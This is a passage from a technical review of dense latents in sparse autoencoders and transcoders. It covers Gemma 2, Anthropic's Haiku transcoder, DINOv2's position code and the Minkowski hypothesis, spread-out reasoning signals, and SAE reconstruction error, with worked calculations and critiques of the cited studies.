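In the formula, the normalisation scale depends on $c^2$, so moving the component away from zero in either direction would raise the entropy. For the pair's combined activation to rise and fall with entropy, the component probably varies around an average well away from zero, with one latent covering the values above that average and the other covering the values below it.

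Other nullspace latents barely affected entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them may carry the attention-sink signal, but the signal is rare, which is hard to reconcile with the latents' density. Cancedda found that some tokens after the first also attract attention from many others, but these make up only 3% of the cases examined across tokens and layers. A latent that simply marked them would have a density well below 0.1. However, the 3% figure comes from a different model and depends on a hand-picked threshold, and a latent could also track a weaker form of the signal on more tokens. Most nullspace latents still have no known function.

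### One pair along the first principal component

The last class contains only the antipodal pair that reconstructs most of the first principal component. The other dense latents lie mostly outside the span of even the top five components. The pair persists when Sun and colleagues change the SAE's L0 or dictionary size, and neither change adds many similar latents. The two latents are generally hard to interpret from the text that activates them.

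Delisle and Tan found two latents along this component in layer 13. This gives the class some independent support, because their TopK SAEs had only 9,216 latents and were trained on a different text dataset. Their criterion corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.77, close to the taxonomy's 0.75. The first component accounts for 78% of the variance in that layer.

If this dominance comes from massive activations, as they argue, the pair mainly reconstructs those few enormous values. That would explain why the pair is hard to interpret, but not why it is active on so many tokens. The component may also carry a smaller signal on ordinary tokens.

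### How the dense subspace changes from layer to layer

The classes follow a rough order through the network. Dense latents in the early layers depend on the current word and its position, those in the middle layers depend on the topic, and many in the last layers depend on the output. The fraction of latents that are dense is stable from layer 5 to layer 23. The jumps at the lower thresholds in the first five layers come mostly from meaningful-word latents, and Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation in SAE training.

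They also compared the dense subspaces of every pair of layers, using latents with a density above 0.2 and the median principal angle between the subspaces. Layers 0 to 4 have similar dense subspaces, layers 10 to 22 share a different one, and the subspaces of the last few layers differ strongly from those of all earlier layers.

Some similarity between neighbouring layers is expected, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. As a control, Sun and colleagues picked 100 random sparse latents per layer and found median angles near 90°. This control is less demanding than it looks, because two random samples of 100 from about 16,000 latents would rarely include the same feature. Their subspaces would therefore differ even if every sparse feature kept its direction from layer to layer. A fairer control would match each sparse latent with its closest counterpart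 in the other layer before comparing the subspaces.

The boundaries between the groups are more informative, because the residual stream alone doesn't explain why the dense subspace changes quickly at some depths and hardly at all at others. The final change happens where the alphabet and nullspace latents appear. A label that fits a dense direction in layer 3 may therefore not describe the dense directions in layer 15.

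### Dense features in a transcoder

Researchers at Anthropic found interpretable dense features in another model, Anthropic's Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict what a network's layers compute, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a collection of preliminary results, includes a short note on the transcoder's ten most frequently active features.

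The researchers had a plausible interpretation for six of the ten features. Many of these concern low-level properties of text, such as content words, line breaks, commas and the likely ends of sentences. The content-word feature looks much like the meaningful-word latents in Gemma, and the sentence features partly resemble the position latents. Anthropic saw a clear counterpart for only one of its features in the earlier workshop study of dense latents, which did not yet include the full taxonomy.

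Anthropic was surprised that dense features remained, because training with 30 million features had ample opportunity to split them into rarer ones. It therefore suspects that all ten dense features have an interpretable role. The argument is suggestive, but a feature can also stay whole because splitting it would not reduce the loss.

The transcoder's dense features do not form antipodal pairs. The two that seem most opposed, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, have a cosine similarity of only −0.14. The features for content words, line breaks and commas are fairly similar to each other, with cosine similarities of about 0.5. Transcoder features represent computations, and two features that respond to opposite situations need not have opposite effects. Antipodal pairs therefore seem to depend on the tool, although dense features appear with both tools.

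### The unexplained majority

Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents. Even that may overstate their understanding, because they count a latent as classified once it passes a cut-off. In layer 25, the alphabet and nullspace classes together cover up to 60% of the dense latents, but the detailed evidence of an effect on entropy comes from a single pair of latents. The interpretations also come mostly from one model, with one dictionary size and one L0 per layer.

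Some of the unexplained latents may carry signals for which the taxonomy has no test, such as token frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move predictions towards or away from the overall frequency distribution of tokens, which models tend to predict when uncertain. Cancedda notes that in Llama 2 13B, the direction amplified most by the unembedding matrix closely tracks token frequency. A model could use such a signal on every token, and correlating each dense latent's activation with the frequency of the current token and of the predicted one would test for it.

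Some dense latents may be mixtures of signals that fail every test when examined one at a time. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that individual latents changed with the random seed, so the share of latents in each class could change if the same SAE were retrained. Predicting position, word type and entropy from all of a layer's dense latents together would give a more stable answer. It would also show how much of the dense subspace's variance these known signals leave unexplained.

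## Always-active position features in the vision model DINOv2

Dense latents also occur in image models. Fel and colleagues found three in DINOv2, all of which carry information about a token's position in the image. Their phrase "partly dense rather than strictly sparse" is based partly on how often latents are active and partly on the geometry of the dictionary and of single images. That geometry can differ from the ideal of sparse, nearly perpendicular features even if no feature is dense.

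### A dictionary built from real activations

The study uses DINOv2-B, which divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and gives each patch a token. A classification token and four register tokens, which handle information about the whole image, bring the total to 261. Each token has an activation vector of 768 entries. Fel and colleagues trained the SAE, a BatchTopK model with 32,000 latents, on 1.4 million ImageNet images. On average, 8 latents are active per token.

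To make the dictionary more stable across training runs, they required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. They grouped the activations into 128,000 clusters, put the cluster centres into a matrix $C$ and wrote the dictionary as $D = SC$, where each row of $S$ holds non-negative weights that add up to 1. A direction for "left" could then be an average over tokens from the left side of many images, which removes differences in content and keeps the shared position.

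### Three outliers in the firing counts

For each latent, Fel and colleagues plotted the number of tokens on which it is active against its mean strength on those tokens. Most latents fall inside a triangle, because rare latents range from weak to strong while frequent ones are mostly weak. Three outliers are active "across the entire dataset" at fairly low strength, and they indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

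The study does not report how dense these latents are per token. "Across the entire dataset" could mean that they are active on every token, or only somewhere in every image. Another latent in the same dictionary is active in every image but only on the classification token, so its density is 100% per image and 0.4% per token. "Elsewhere" latents, by contrast, are active across an image that contains a certain object, except on the object itself. If the one for rabbits is active on 180 tokens in one of every 1,000 images, its density per token is only 0.07%, although it covers most of each image in which it is active.

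Since the densities add up to the average L0, each assumption about the three position latents implies a share of the budget of 8:

| Where each latent is active, in every image | Density per token | Active latents per token, all three together | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 261 tokens | 100% | 3.00 | 38% |
| Half of the patches | 49% | 1.47 | 18% |
| Four of the 16 rows or columns | 25% | 0.74 | 9% |
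| One row or column | 6% | 0.18 | 2% |
| A single token | 0.4% | 0.01 | 0.1% |

A density of 25% to 49% seems most likely, because a latent that marks the left side would naturally be active on a quarter to a half of the patches. If the left and right latents were both active on every token, they could encode position only through differences in strength. At 25% to 49%, the three latents would make up 0.01% of the dictionary but account for 9% to 18% of all activity. Each would be active at least a thousand times as often as the average latent. Because they are weak, they would contribute less to the reconstruction than their share of activity suggests. At a density of 49% and half the strength of other latents, they would supply about 5% of the summed squared activations.

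Anyone with access to the dictionary could replace these estimates with a count. Bohacek's *RA-SAE-DINOv2-32k* describes a public SAE of the same type and size, trained with 5 active latents per token on 1.28 million images. Running this SAE once over those images, about 334 million tokens, would give the density of every latent. It would also show whether similar position latents appear when fewer latents can be active per token. Three latents active on every token would account for 60% of this SAE's activations.

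### What three latents can support

Three latents out of 32,000, from one dictionary for one model, are weak evidence for a general claim about density. Fel and colleagues do not report retraining after removing these latents, or changing their activity to see how the model's output responds. The evidence for dense latents in Gemma is stronger on both counts.

DINOv2 may also have more dense signal than the small number of dense latents suggests. In the 2024 comparisons of SAE designs, dense latents mostly disappeared from the sparsest SAEs, and this dictionary's budget of 8 active latents per token is very small. The dictionary also misses up to 12% of the variance, which could include dense signals. Finally, a density threshold computed over all tokens can't detect signals confined to special tokens, because even a latent active on all four register tokens in every image would have a density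 of only 1.5%. Hundreds of latents in this dictionary are active only on register tokens, and the ones that Fel and colleagues inspected respond to global properties such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style.

Every patch has a position, so if the network preserves this information at all, it probably does so on every patch token. Testing this directly on the activations, without an SAE, gives better evidence than the three latents do.

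### Position shrinks to a plane

Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify which of the 256 patches a token came from, using activations from 1 million images. The classifier learns a weight vector for each position, and the rank of the resulting 256 × 768 matrix indicates how many dimensions the position code uses. Accuracy is nearly perfect in the early layers, and exact position remains decodable up to layer 8 of 12, after which accuracy drops sharply. The rank starts high and falls steadily to about 2 in the final layers. Averaging the activations at each position, instead of training a classifier, gave a similar result.

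Fel and colleagues compare the early layers to place cells, neurons in the rat brain that each respond to one location. The late layers look more like a code with one axis for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical. If this comparison is right, position information changes from sparse to dense between the early and late layers. A feature for "row 3, column 7" is active on one patch in 256, while a horizontal coordinate has a value on every patch.

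A plane can hold 256 distinct points, so the lower rank alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. More likely, neighbouring positions have moved so close together that, given the variation in image content, a decoder can't reliably tell them apart. It might still distinguish left from right, but not column 7 from column 8.

The plane may also explain why the SAE has three position latents. SAE activations can't be negative, so the SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point of a plane. Left, right and bottom would suffice if the left and right directions also pointed slightly upwards. This is only a conjecture, because Fel and colleagues do not report how the three directions lie relative to the plane. Computing principal angles would be an easy way to check this.

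Two dense dimensions out of 768 hardly interfere with the sparse features. The late layers of DINOv2 therefore fit the mixture described in the first section, with a very small dense part. The dense part resembles the position latents in Gemma 2, except that position in an image has two coordinates.

### What remains after removing position

The tokens of a single image vary mostly along a few principal components. Colouring each patch by the top three components produces a smooth map that follows the outlines of objects. Fel and colleagues found that the map of a rabbit image stayed smooth after they removed the position directions from its tokens, which suggests that position alone does not explain the smoothness. They also found that position correlates mainly with components around the third to fifth, not with the largest ones.

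Position is therefore not the main source of variation within an image. The remaining variation could still be sparse, because the tokens of one image would also occupy few dimensions under a purely sparse code. If a photo of a rabbit on grass activates 15 latents in total, its patches vary within at most 15 dimensions, and the next photo can use a different 15. A dense feature has to vary along the same direction in most images, and a separate PCA for each image can't show that.

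The smoothness may also arise because neighbouring patches usually show the same object. Fel and colleagues argue correctly that PCA is linear and can't create such structure by itself, but the structure could still come from the photographs rather than from how the model organises its representations. They also projected the tokens of five snow leopard images onto shared axes and found that the leopards lined up, but a sparse feature for leopards would produce the same alignment.

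### Crowded directions

The linear representation hypothesis also requires nearly perpendicular directions. To see how close the DINOv2 dictionary comes to this ideal, Fel and colleagues compared it with a Grassmannian frame, a set of unit vectors spread out so that the largest absolute overlap between any two is as small as possible. This largest overlap is called the coherence, $\mu$. Computing an approximate frame of 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions took six hours on a GPU and gave a coherence of 0.066. No set of $c$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions can do better than the Welch bound,

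$$\mu \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{c-d}{d\,(c-1)}},$$

which is 0.036 here, so the computed frame is within a factor of two of the limit. For random directions, the largest overlap would be about 0.2.

The dictionary's directions started out random and came to overlap more during training, moving away from the Grassmannian ideal of minimal overlap. Most pairs of directions still overlap little, but a minority form tight clusters. Some of the clustering follows the tasks that people use DINOv2 for. For example, the 100 latents that matter most for image segmentation overlap more with each other than randomly chosen latents do, and the top 50 all respond to object borders.

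The dictionary's singular values also fall quickly, which means that its directions concentrate in a limited number of dimensions. This is closely related to the overlaps. For unit vectors $D_i$ and singular values $\sigma_j$,

$$\frac{1}{c^2}\sum_{i,k}(D_i \cdot D_k)^2 \;=\; \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^4}{\big(\sum_j \sigma_j^2\big)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is one divided by the participation ratio of the squared singular values. The root-mean-square overlap is 0.036 if the dictionary fills all 768 dimensions evenly and 0.1 if it effectively fills only 100. The quickly falling spectrum therefore implies larger overlaps on average, so the spectrum and the overlaps are not independent evidence against the ideal.

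Neither observation is evidence about density, which is a property of $Z$ rather than $D$. Thousands of rare features can share 100 dimensions, and a sparse code can tolerate a fair amount of the resulting interference. If 7 other latents are active at equal strength, the noise in reading one latent has a standard deviation of about 0.10 with 768 effective dimensions and 0.26 with 100.

The crowding may also reflect the SAE more than the model's features. Fel and colleagues suggest that the activations vary more in some directions than in others, and that an SAE trained to minimise squared error puts more latents where the variance is high. Their requirement that each direction be a mixture of real activations probably strengthens this effect, since such mixtures are also spread unevenly. The random and Grassmannian baselines don't have this restriction, so a dictionary of random mixtures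 of activations would be a fairer comparison.

### Opposite directions and co-activation

Some pairs of latents point in nearly opposite directions, such as those for vertical and horizontal lines or for white and black shirts. These pairs are not in themselves a sign of density, although most of the very frequent latents in Gemma have a partner of this kind. Few patches of a typical photo show a white shirt, and sparse features also formed opposite pairs in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. A Grassmannian frame excludes such pairs only because it treats an overlap of −1 as just as bad as an overlap of +1. Fel and colleagues list the pairs among the observations compatible with sparse linear coding.

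They also tested whether latents that are active together have similar directions. The matrix $Z^\top Z$ records how strongly each pair of latents is active together, and $DD^\top$ records how much their directions overlap. The correlation between the two is only $r = 0.28$, so either one accounts for about 8% of the variance in the other. Even this weak link may have a trivial cause, as Fel and colleagues note in a footnote. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products gives

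$$\sum_{i,k}(Z^\top Z)_{ik}\,(DD^\top)_{ik} \;=\; \|ZD\|^2 \;\approx\; \|A\|^2,$$

which is always positive. The correlation coefficient also subtracts averages, so its sign isn't strictly guaranteed, but a dictionary that reconstructs its data well will tend to show some positive correlation whatever the model's features are like.

The co-activation matrix has no obvious groups of latents. Its eigenvalues fall smoothly, at a rate between those of a random matrix with the same sparsity and a shuffled copy of the matrix.

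### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis to explain the clusters and the smooth variation within images. In this hypothesis, concepts are points, called archetypes, rather than directions. The archetypes form groups called tiles, perhaps one for animals, one for positions and one for depth. A token's activation vector is the sum of weighted averages of archetypes, one from each active tile. In the animal tile, for example, the average might be 80% rabbit and 20% fox.

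All possible weighted averages of the archetypes in tile $i$ form a polytope $P_i$, which is the convex hull of those archetypes. With $m$ tiles, the hypothesis has two conditions:

- Minkowski sum: the set of activation vectors is $X = P_1 \oplus \dots \oplus P_m$, which contains every vector that one can form by adding one point from each polytope. For example, the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment is a rectangle.
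- Block-convex coding: each activation vector is $x = \sum_{i \in S} z_i A_i$, where $A_i$ lists the archetypes of tile $i$, the weights in each $z_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and the set $S$ of active tiles is small compared with $m$.

The conditions could conflict, because the Minkowski sum takes a point from every polytope but the code uses only a few. They are consistent if each inactive tile can contribute the zero vector, or if $X$ is a union of smaller sums. Fel and colleagues mention such a union for inputs that select different tiles.

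The hypothesis still assumes sparsity, but for tiles instead of individual latents. A position tile would be dense because it would be active on every patch, while an animal tile would be active on only some patches. The hypothesis allows dense features but does not predict them, so evidence for it would not show that DINOv2's representations are dense.

### The argument from attention

An attention head assigns a weight $\alpha_j$ to each token $j$ and outputs $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is a value vector computed from that token. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the output lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. A linear map turns this hull into another convex hull. The layer applies such a map $W^{(h)}$ to the output of each head $h$ and adds up the results:

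$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_j \alpha_{h,j}\,W^{(h)}v_{h,j}.$$

The combined output $y$ therefore lies in a Minkowski sum of $H$ polytopes, one per head.

The proof is sound, but attention still differs considerably from what the hypothesis describes. The value vectors change from image to image, so each image has its own polytopes, while the hypothesis requires one set of archetypes for the whole layer. Every head also contributes to every token, so all the tiles would be active instead of only a few. Finally, the attention output is only part of the activation vector. The network adds it to the token's existing vector, and a nonlinear sublayer then adds its own output.

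Fel and colleagues also prove that a head can reach its entire polytope if its attention scores can take any combination of values. This condition can't hold for 261 tokens in DINOv2-B, because each head computes its scores from vectors with only 64 entries. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the heads might still reach their entire polytopes without meeting it.

### Three tests of the hypothesis

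The most direct test of the hypothesis uses archetypal analysis, which chooses a few archetypes, each a mixture of data points, and rebuilds every data point as a mixture of them. This corresponds to the hypothesis with a single tile. With about 10 archetypes per image, the method matched the SAE's reconstruction error. Fel and colleagues found this impressive because archetypal analysis is much more constrained than an SAE.

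Archetypal analysis has more freedom than the SAE in one important respect, though, because it chooses new archetypes for each image while the SAE uses one dictionary for all of them. PCA would also fit at least as well, since ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions and PCA finds the nine-dimensional flat space with the smallest squared error. The good fit therefore mostly confirms that the tokens of an image occupy few dimensions. Comparing archetypal analysis with PCA at the same number of dimensions would be more informative. If restricting tokens to mixtures of archetypes added very little error, that would support convexity.

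Another test compares two routes between pairs of tokens. A straight line soon leaves the region where real tokens lie, but a path through a graph of nearest neighbours stays close to it. The second result is almost guaranteed, since the path runs from one real token to the next. The first is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex polytopes is convex and therefore contains the whole line between any two of its points. A union of several such sums would allow the line to leave, but many other shapes would also allow this.

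The last test is for groups of archetypes that are active together. Fel and colleagues sorted the archetypes by clustering, and the sorted co-activation matrix showed blocks along the diagonal. However, sorting can produce visible blocks even in a matrix without real groups, and the SAE's own co-activation matrix showed little sign of groups. Sorting a shuffled matrix in the same way would show how much of the pattern could come from sorting alone.

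Fel and colleagues call their results compatible evidence rather than proof, and they note that other geometries could produce the same patterns. They treat their hypothesis as a refinement of the linear representation hypothesis and do not claim that their findings contradict it.

The activations of one layer aren't enough to settle the question, because many sets of polytopes have the same Minkowski sum. For example, a rectangle is the sum of two perpendicular segments, but each segment is also the sum of two shorter ones, whose lengths can be chosen in infinitely many ways. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest using attention weights and earlier layers as well. Steering might provide another test. If a concept is a landmark, pushing an activation vector towards it should help only until the vector reaches it, whereas a direction has no natural end point. Very strong steering can also break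 a model for other reasons, so the test would have to show that the best strength matches the distance to the landmark.

DINOv2's training may itself create the archetypes. Its two training objectives each compare the model's outputs with 128,000 prototypes, which Fel and colleagues think favours representations that are mixtures of a few anchor points, or archetypes. Testing a vision model trained without prototypes would show whether the archetypes depend on this training method. It could also show whether position shrinks to a plane in that model too, which matters more for the question of density.

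## Dense signals spread over many directions

The dense signals in Gemma 2 and DINOv2 occupy few directions, and each direction carries enough of the activation for an SAE to give it a latent. A signal could also be present on every token but spread over so many directions that none carries much of it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple model of this case to explain why latents that seem to represent a language model's reasoning may only respond to words that often accompany reasoning, such as "wait".

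### What the penalty keeps

In the model, an activation vector on reasoning text combines one stable direction with a lot of variation:

$$h = a\,v_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} x_i v_i, \qquad x_i \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{b^2}{k-1}\right).$$

The direction $v_1$ represents the recurring cue, and the other $k-1$ directions represent whatever differs between equivalent pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing or the division into steps. All the directions are perpendicular to each other, and the energy (squared length) of the variation averages $b^2$ regardless of $k$.

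Ma and colleagues assume that the SAE already has the right dictionary, so any loss comes from the sparsity penalty. The code $z$ minimises

$$\Big\|h - \sum_i z_i v_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, this splits into a separate problem for each coordinate, $(x_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda|z_i|$, with $x_1 = a$. For positive $z_i$, the derivative is zero at $z_i = x_i - \lambda/2$. If $x_i$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best choice is zero. With both signs included, the solution is

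$$z_i = \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right).$$

The penalty therefore removes every coordinate below a cut-off of $\lambda/2$ and shrinks the others by the same amount.

If $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and there are 400 other directions, each of the 400 coordinates has a standard deviation of $4/\sqrt{400} = 0.2$. With a cut-off of 0.8, a coordinate survives only if it is at least four standard deviations from zero. A given coordinate survives on about one token in 16,000, and at least one of the 400 survives on about one token in 40. The 400 coordinates hold 16 of the 17 units of energy in the activation vector, but only about 0.0001 units of that energy remain in the code. The cue always survives, although the penalty shrinks it from 1 to 0.2. It supplies 6% of the energy in the activation vector and over 99% of the energy in the code.

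The loss depends on how thinly the 16 units are spread:

| Other directions | Standard deviation of each | Coordinates above the cut-off, per token | Energy kept, with shrinkage | Energy kept, without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 15.7 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The last column applies to JumpReLU. Ma and colleagues prove that, under the L1 penalty, the energy kept is at most $b^2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-u^2/2}/u$, where $u = \lambda\sqrt{k-1}/(2b)$ is the cut-off in standard deviations. For fixed $b$, this bound falls exponentially with the number of directions. If $b$ grew in proportion to $\sqrt{k-1}$, each direction would keep its strength and $u$ would not change, so high dimension alone does not cause the loss.

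A larger dictionary would not help much. If an SAE had 16,384 random directions in this 400-dimensional space, the best match for a given token's variation would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with it and so account for only about 4% of its energy.

Such a signal would be almost invisible in the density histogram. It is present on every token, but each of its directions passes the cut-off on only 0.006% of tokens, so it would appear as a few hundred extremely rare latents or not at all.

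The result assumes that every direction carries a little of the signal on every token. Suppose instead that each of the 400 coordinates is zero on 99% of tokens and equals +2 or −2 on the rest. The variance of each coordinate is still 0.04 and the average energy is still 16, but about four coordinates per token are well above the cut-off, and a JumpReLU SAE would keep all of them. Differences in phrasing could easily be sparse in this way. Because the theorem assumes a dense signal, we can't use it to determine whether reasoning is dense.

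### The TopK rule

Ma and colleagues also analyse TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest coordinates at full strength. The cue loses its place only if at least $K$ of the other coordinates exceed it, and in the example their bound on the chance of this is 0.3%. For the other coordinates, they prove that the expected share of energy kept is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\Big(2\ln\big(2(k-1)\big) + 2\Big).$$

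With 400 directions and $K = 10$, the bound is 38%, and TopK actually keeps about 16% of the energy. With $K = 50$, TopK keeps about half the energy, and the bound is uninformative because it is above 100%.

TopK loses much less of the signal than the penalty does because it must keep $K$ latents active on every token. With $K = 50$, each coordinate is active on about 12% of tokens. Each coordinate has one latent for each sign, so there are 800 latents with a density of about 6%. In a real SAE, other features would compete for the $K$ places, but signals spread over many directions may still be one reason why TopK SAEs had so many latents with densities above 1% in the 2024 comparisons.

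### Looking for reasoning latents

The experiments test latents that earlier researchers would have called reasoning features. Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, a large text collection, with 1,000 texts from each of two collections of written-out reasoning, one on difficult mathematics problems (s1K) and one on general questions. They cut every text to at most 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages for reasoning and ordinary texts divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. These candidates did distinguish the two kinds of text, with an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments.

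The next step was to insert a few of each candidate's most activating tokens into ordinary texts, usually three tokens among 64. If this raised the candidate's activation by a $d$ of at least 0.8, the researchers called it token-driven. A $d$ below 0.2 counted as no meaningful response. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens and used the strongest effect. The ranges below cover both reasoning collections and, for Gemma 3, three layers:

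| Model | Latents in the SAE | Token-driven candidates | No meaningful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 16,384 | 23–54% | 17–55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16,384 | 39–66% | 10–28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65,536 | 25–46% | 23–41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 26–37% | 17–33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | 6–8% | 54–57% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 1–2% | 44–57% |

In the main experiments, on Gemma 3 and the DeepSeek model, 45% to 90% of candidates responded to inserted tokens, counting small effects. In Gemma 2, very few candidates responded strongly.

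Even when the average response to insertion was strong, it did not always match the response to reasoning text. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the mean activation of the candidates was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. The median rose from 26 on ordinary text to 69 after insertion, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so insertion closed only about a third of the gap between the medians.

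Google's Gemini 3 Pro then examined up to 20 of the unresponsive candidates per configuration. It guessed what pattern each latent detected, then wrote non-reasoning texts that contained the pattern and paraphrases of reasoning texts that avoided it. To count as a counterexample, a non-reasoning text had to activate the latent at more than half of its highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase had to keep the activation below 5% of that maximum. Gemini classified none of the 248 latents in the main experiments as genuine reasoning features, and none in the additional experiments. One latent in Gemma 3 4B responded to words like "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step descriptions, including instructions for packing china.

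Some of these counterexamples are debatable. A plan for packing china arguably involves a little reasoning, and some of the paraphrases summarise a calculation without carrying it out. The search was also adversarial, with up to ten rounds of five candidates of each kind, so even a good detector of some other concept might have failed. Running the same search on latents with well-established meanings would show how often good detectors fail.

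The steering experiment adds little evidence. Amplifying one of three candidates in Gemma 3 12B left accuracy on a mathematics competition unchanged, and amplifying either of the others lowered it. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the lowest score suggests that strong steering disrupted the model's answers altogether. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, also points out that steering and counterexamples test different claims. A latent can help cause a reasoning strategy even if it responds to a phrase.

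### Surface cues or a hidden signal

These results are good evidence that the selected latents respond to surface cues. They don't provide evidence of a dense reasoning signal, because the experiments examined only individual latents. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be distributed over many latents or represented nonlinearly.

The procedure would also have missed some dense latents. Suppose a latent activates on 30% of tokens in ordinary text and 60% in reasoning text, always at the same strength. Its highest activation in 64 tokens would be the same for practically every text, so it would never become a candidate. Averaging its activation over tokens would have revealed the difference. In addition, the Gemma 3 SAEs come from Gemma Scope 2, whose training penalizes latents that activate frequently.

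Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Beyond Token Scale* that token-level SAEs miss a reasoning signal that a sparse code can represent. They trained SAEs on the average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open language model. These SAEs detected 66% of the cases in which a text abandons one approach and tries another, even after the researchers removed the verbal cues. SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%.

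Averaging over a passage preserves persistent signals and reduces independent variation. If a signal has a strength of 0.5 on every token of a 64-token passage, its average is still 0.5, while the standard deviation of independent variation falls from 0.2 to 0.025. A weak but persistent signal can therefore get its own latent in the averaged data even if it stays below the threshold on each token. The result is consistent with a signal that is dense within a passage, but it suggests that representing this signal does not require hundreds of directions.

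### Reconstruction error as possible dense structure

If an SAE drops a thinly spread signal, the signal becomes part of the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. Gao and colleagues suggested that the floor in their error curves might come from such signals. Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation vector to the error on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000.

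The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE, and explained less for larger dictionaries and higher L0. A separate linear fit predicted the squared length of the error much better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. The error predicted by the map had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation vector, so the map was doing more than correcting for reconstructions that were too short.

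The linear part of the error also affects the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, the predictions got worse. Adding back either the linear part of the error or the rest improved them roughly in proportion to the size of the part added.

In the example with 400 directions, a linear map could predict the error almost perfectly from the activation vector, since the error is nearly the projection of that vector onto those directions. But the same would be true if the 400 directions held sparse features that the SAE had not learned, because a projection is linear whether its coordinates are active on every token or on one in a thousand. A linear map can therefore show which directions the SAE fails to reconstruct, but not how often they are active.

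Engels and colleagues make the ambiguity explicit by dividing the error into three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{Dense}(x) + \sum_{i>m} w_i y_i + \text{Introduced}(x).$$

The sum contains the sparse features beyond the $m$ that the SAE has learned, and the last term contains its errors on those $m$. "Dense" here means anything that does not fit into a few linear directions, including noise and nonlinear features, rather than latents that fire often. Strong dense signals in a few directions would mostly be in $\hat{x}$, because an SAE can use some of its latents to represent them.

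The predictable length of the error seems at first to be evidence for unlearned sparse features. Suppose features have perpendicular unit directions $y_i$, and each is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length of their sum is then exactly the sum's dot product with $\sum_i s_i y_i$, so it is linearly predictable. The squared length of a Gaussian signal $x$ centred on zero is not linearly predictable from $x$, because $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely and have the same length. Engels and colleagues therefore conclude that the errors consist mostly of sparse features the SAE has not learned.

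However, a thinly spread signal also has a nearly constant length. In the example, its energy is 16 with a standard deviation of 1.1. If the error also contains independent rare features of strength 2, averaging one active per token, they add 4 units of energy with a standard deviation of 4 and cause nearly all the variation in length. A linear fit could then explain 93% of that variation, even though 80% of the error's energy is dense.

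In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the linear part of the SAE error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. The linear error that disappeared probably consisted of sparse features that the larger SAEs had learned. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on the linear error of an SAE with 16,000 latents. The new SAE explained about 46% of the variance, which also suggests that a good part of this error has structure a sparse code can use.

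Some linear error remained when the curves were extrapolated to very large dictionaries. This remainder is the best candidate for a dense component, but it depends on the extrapolation. The method recovered known amounts of noise added to SAE reconstructions, which are sparse sums by construction, but it failed on sums of random vectors even when no noise was added.

Later work supports the idea that unlearned features make up part of the linear error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 using only medical text. On that text, these SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs at the same L0, and their remaining error was less linearly predictable. The language model was the same, so a sparse code must be able to capture some of the general-purpose SAEs' linear error. This does not rule out a dense component,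 since a signal that spans 400 directions across all text might span only 100 in medical text, where an SAE would capture more of it. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still describes dense structure as a proposed explanation of the error.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that squared error measures how far a reconstruction is from the activation vector, but not whether a given property can still be predicted from the reconstruction. In the example, a later layer could read any of the 400 coordinates exactly because their directions are perpendicular, but the SAE would discard nearly all of them.

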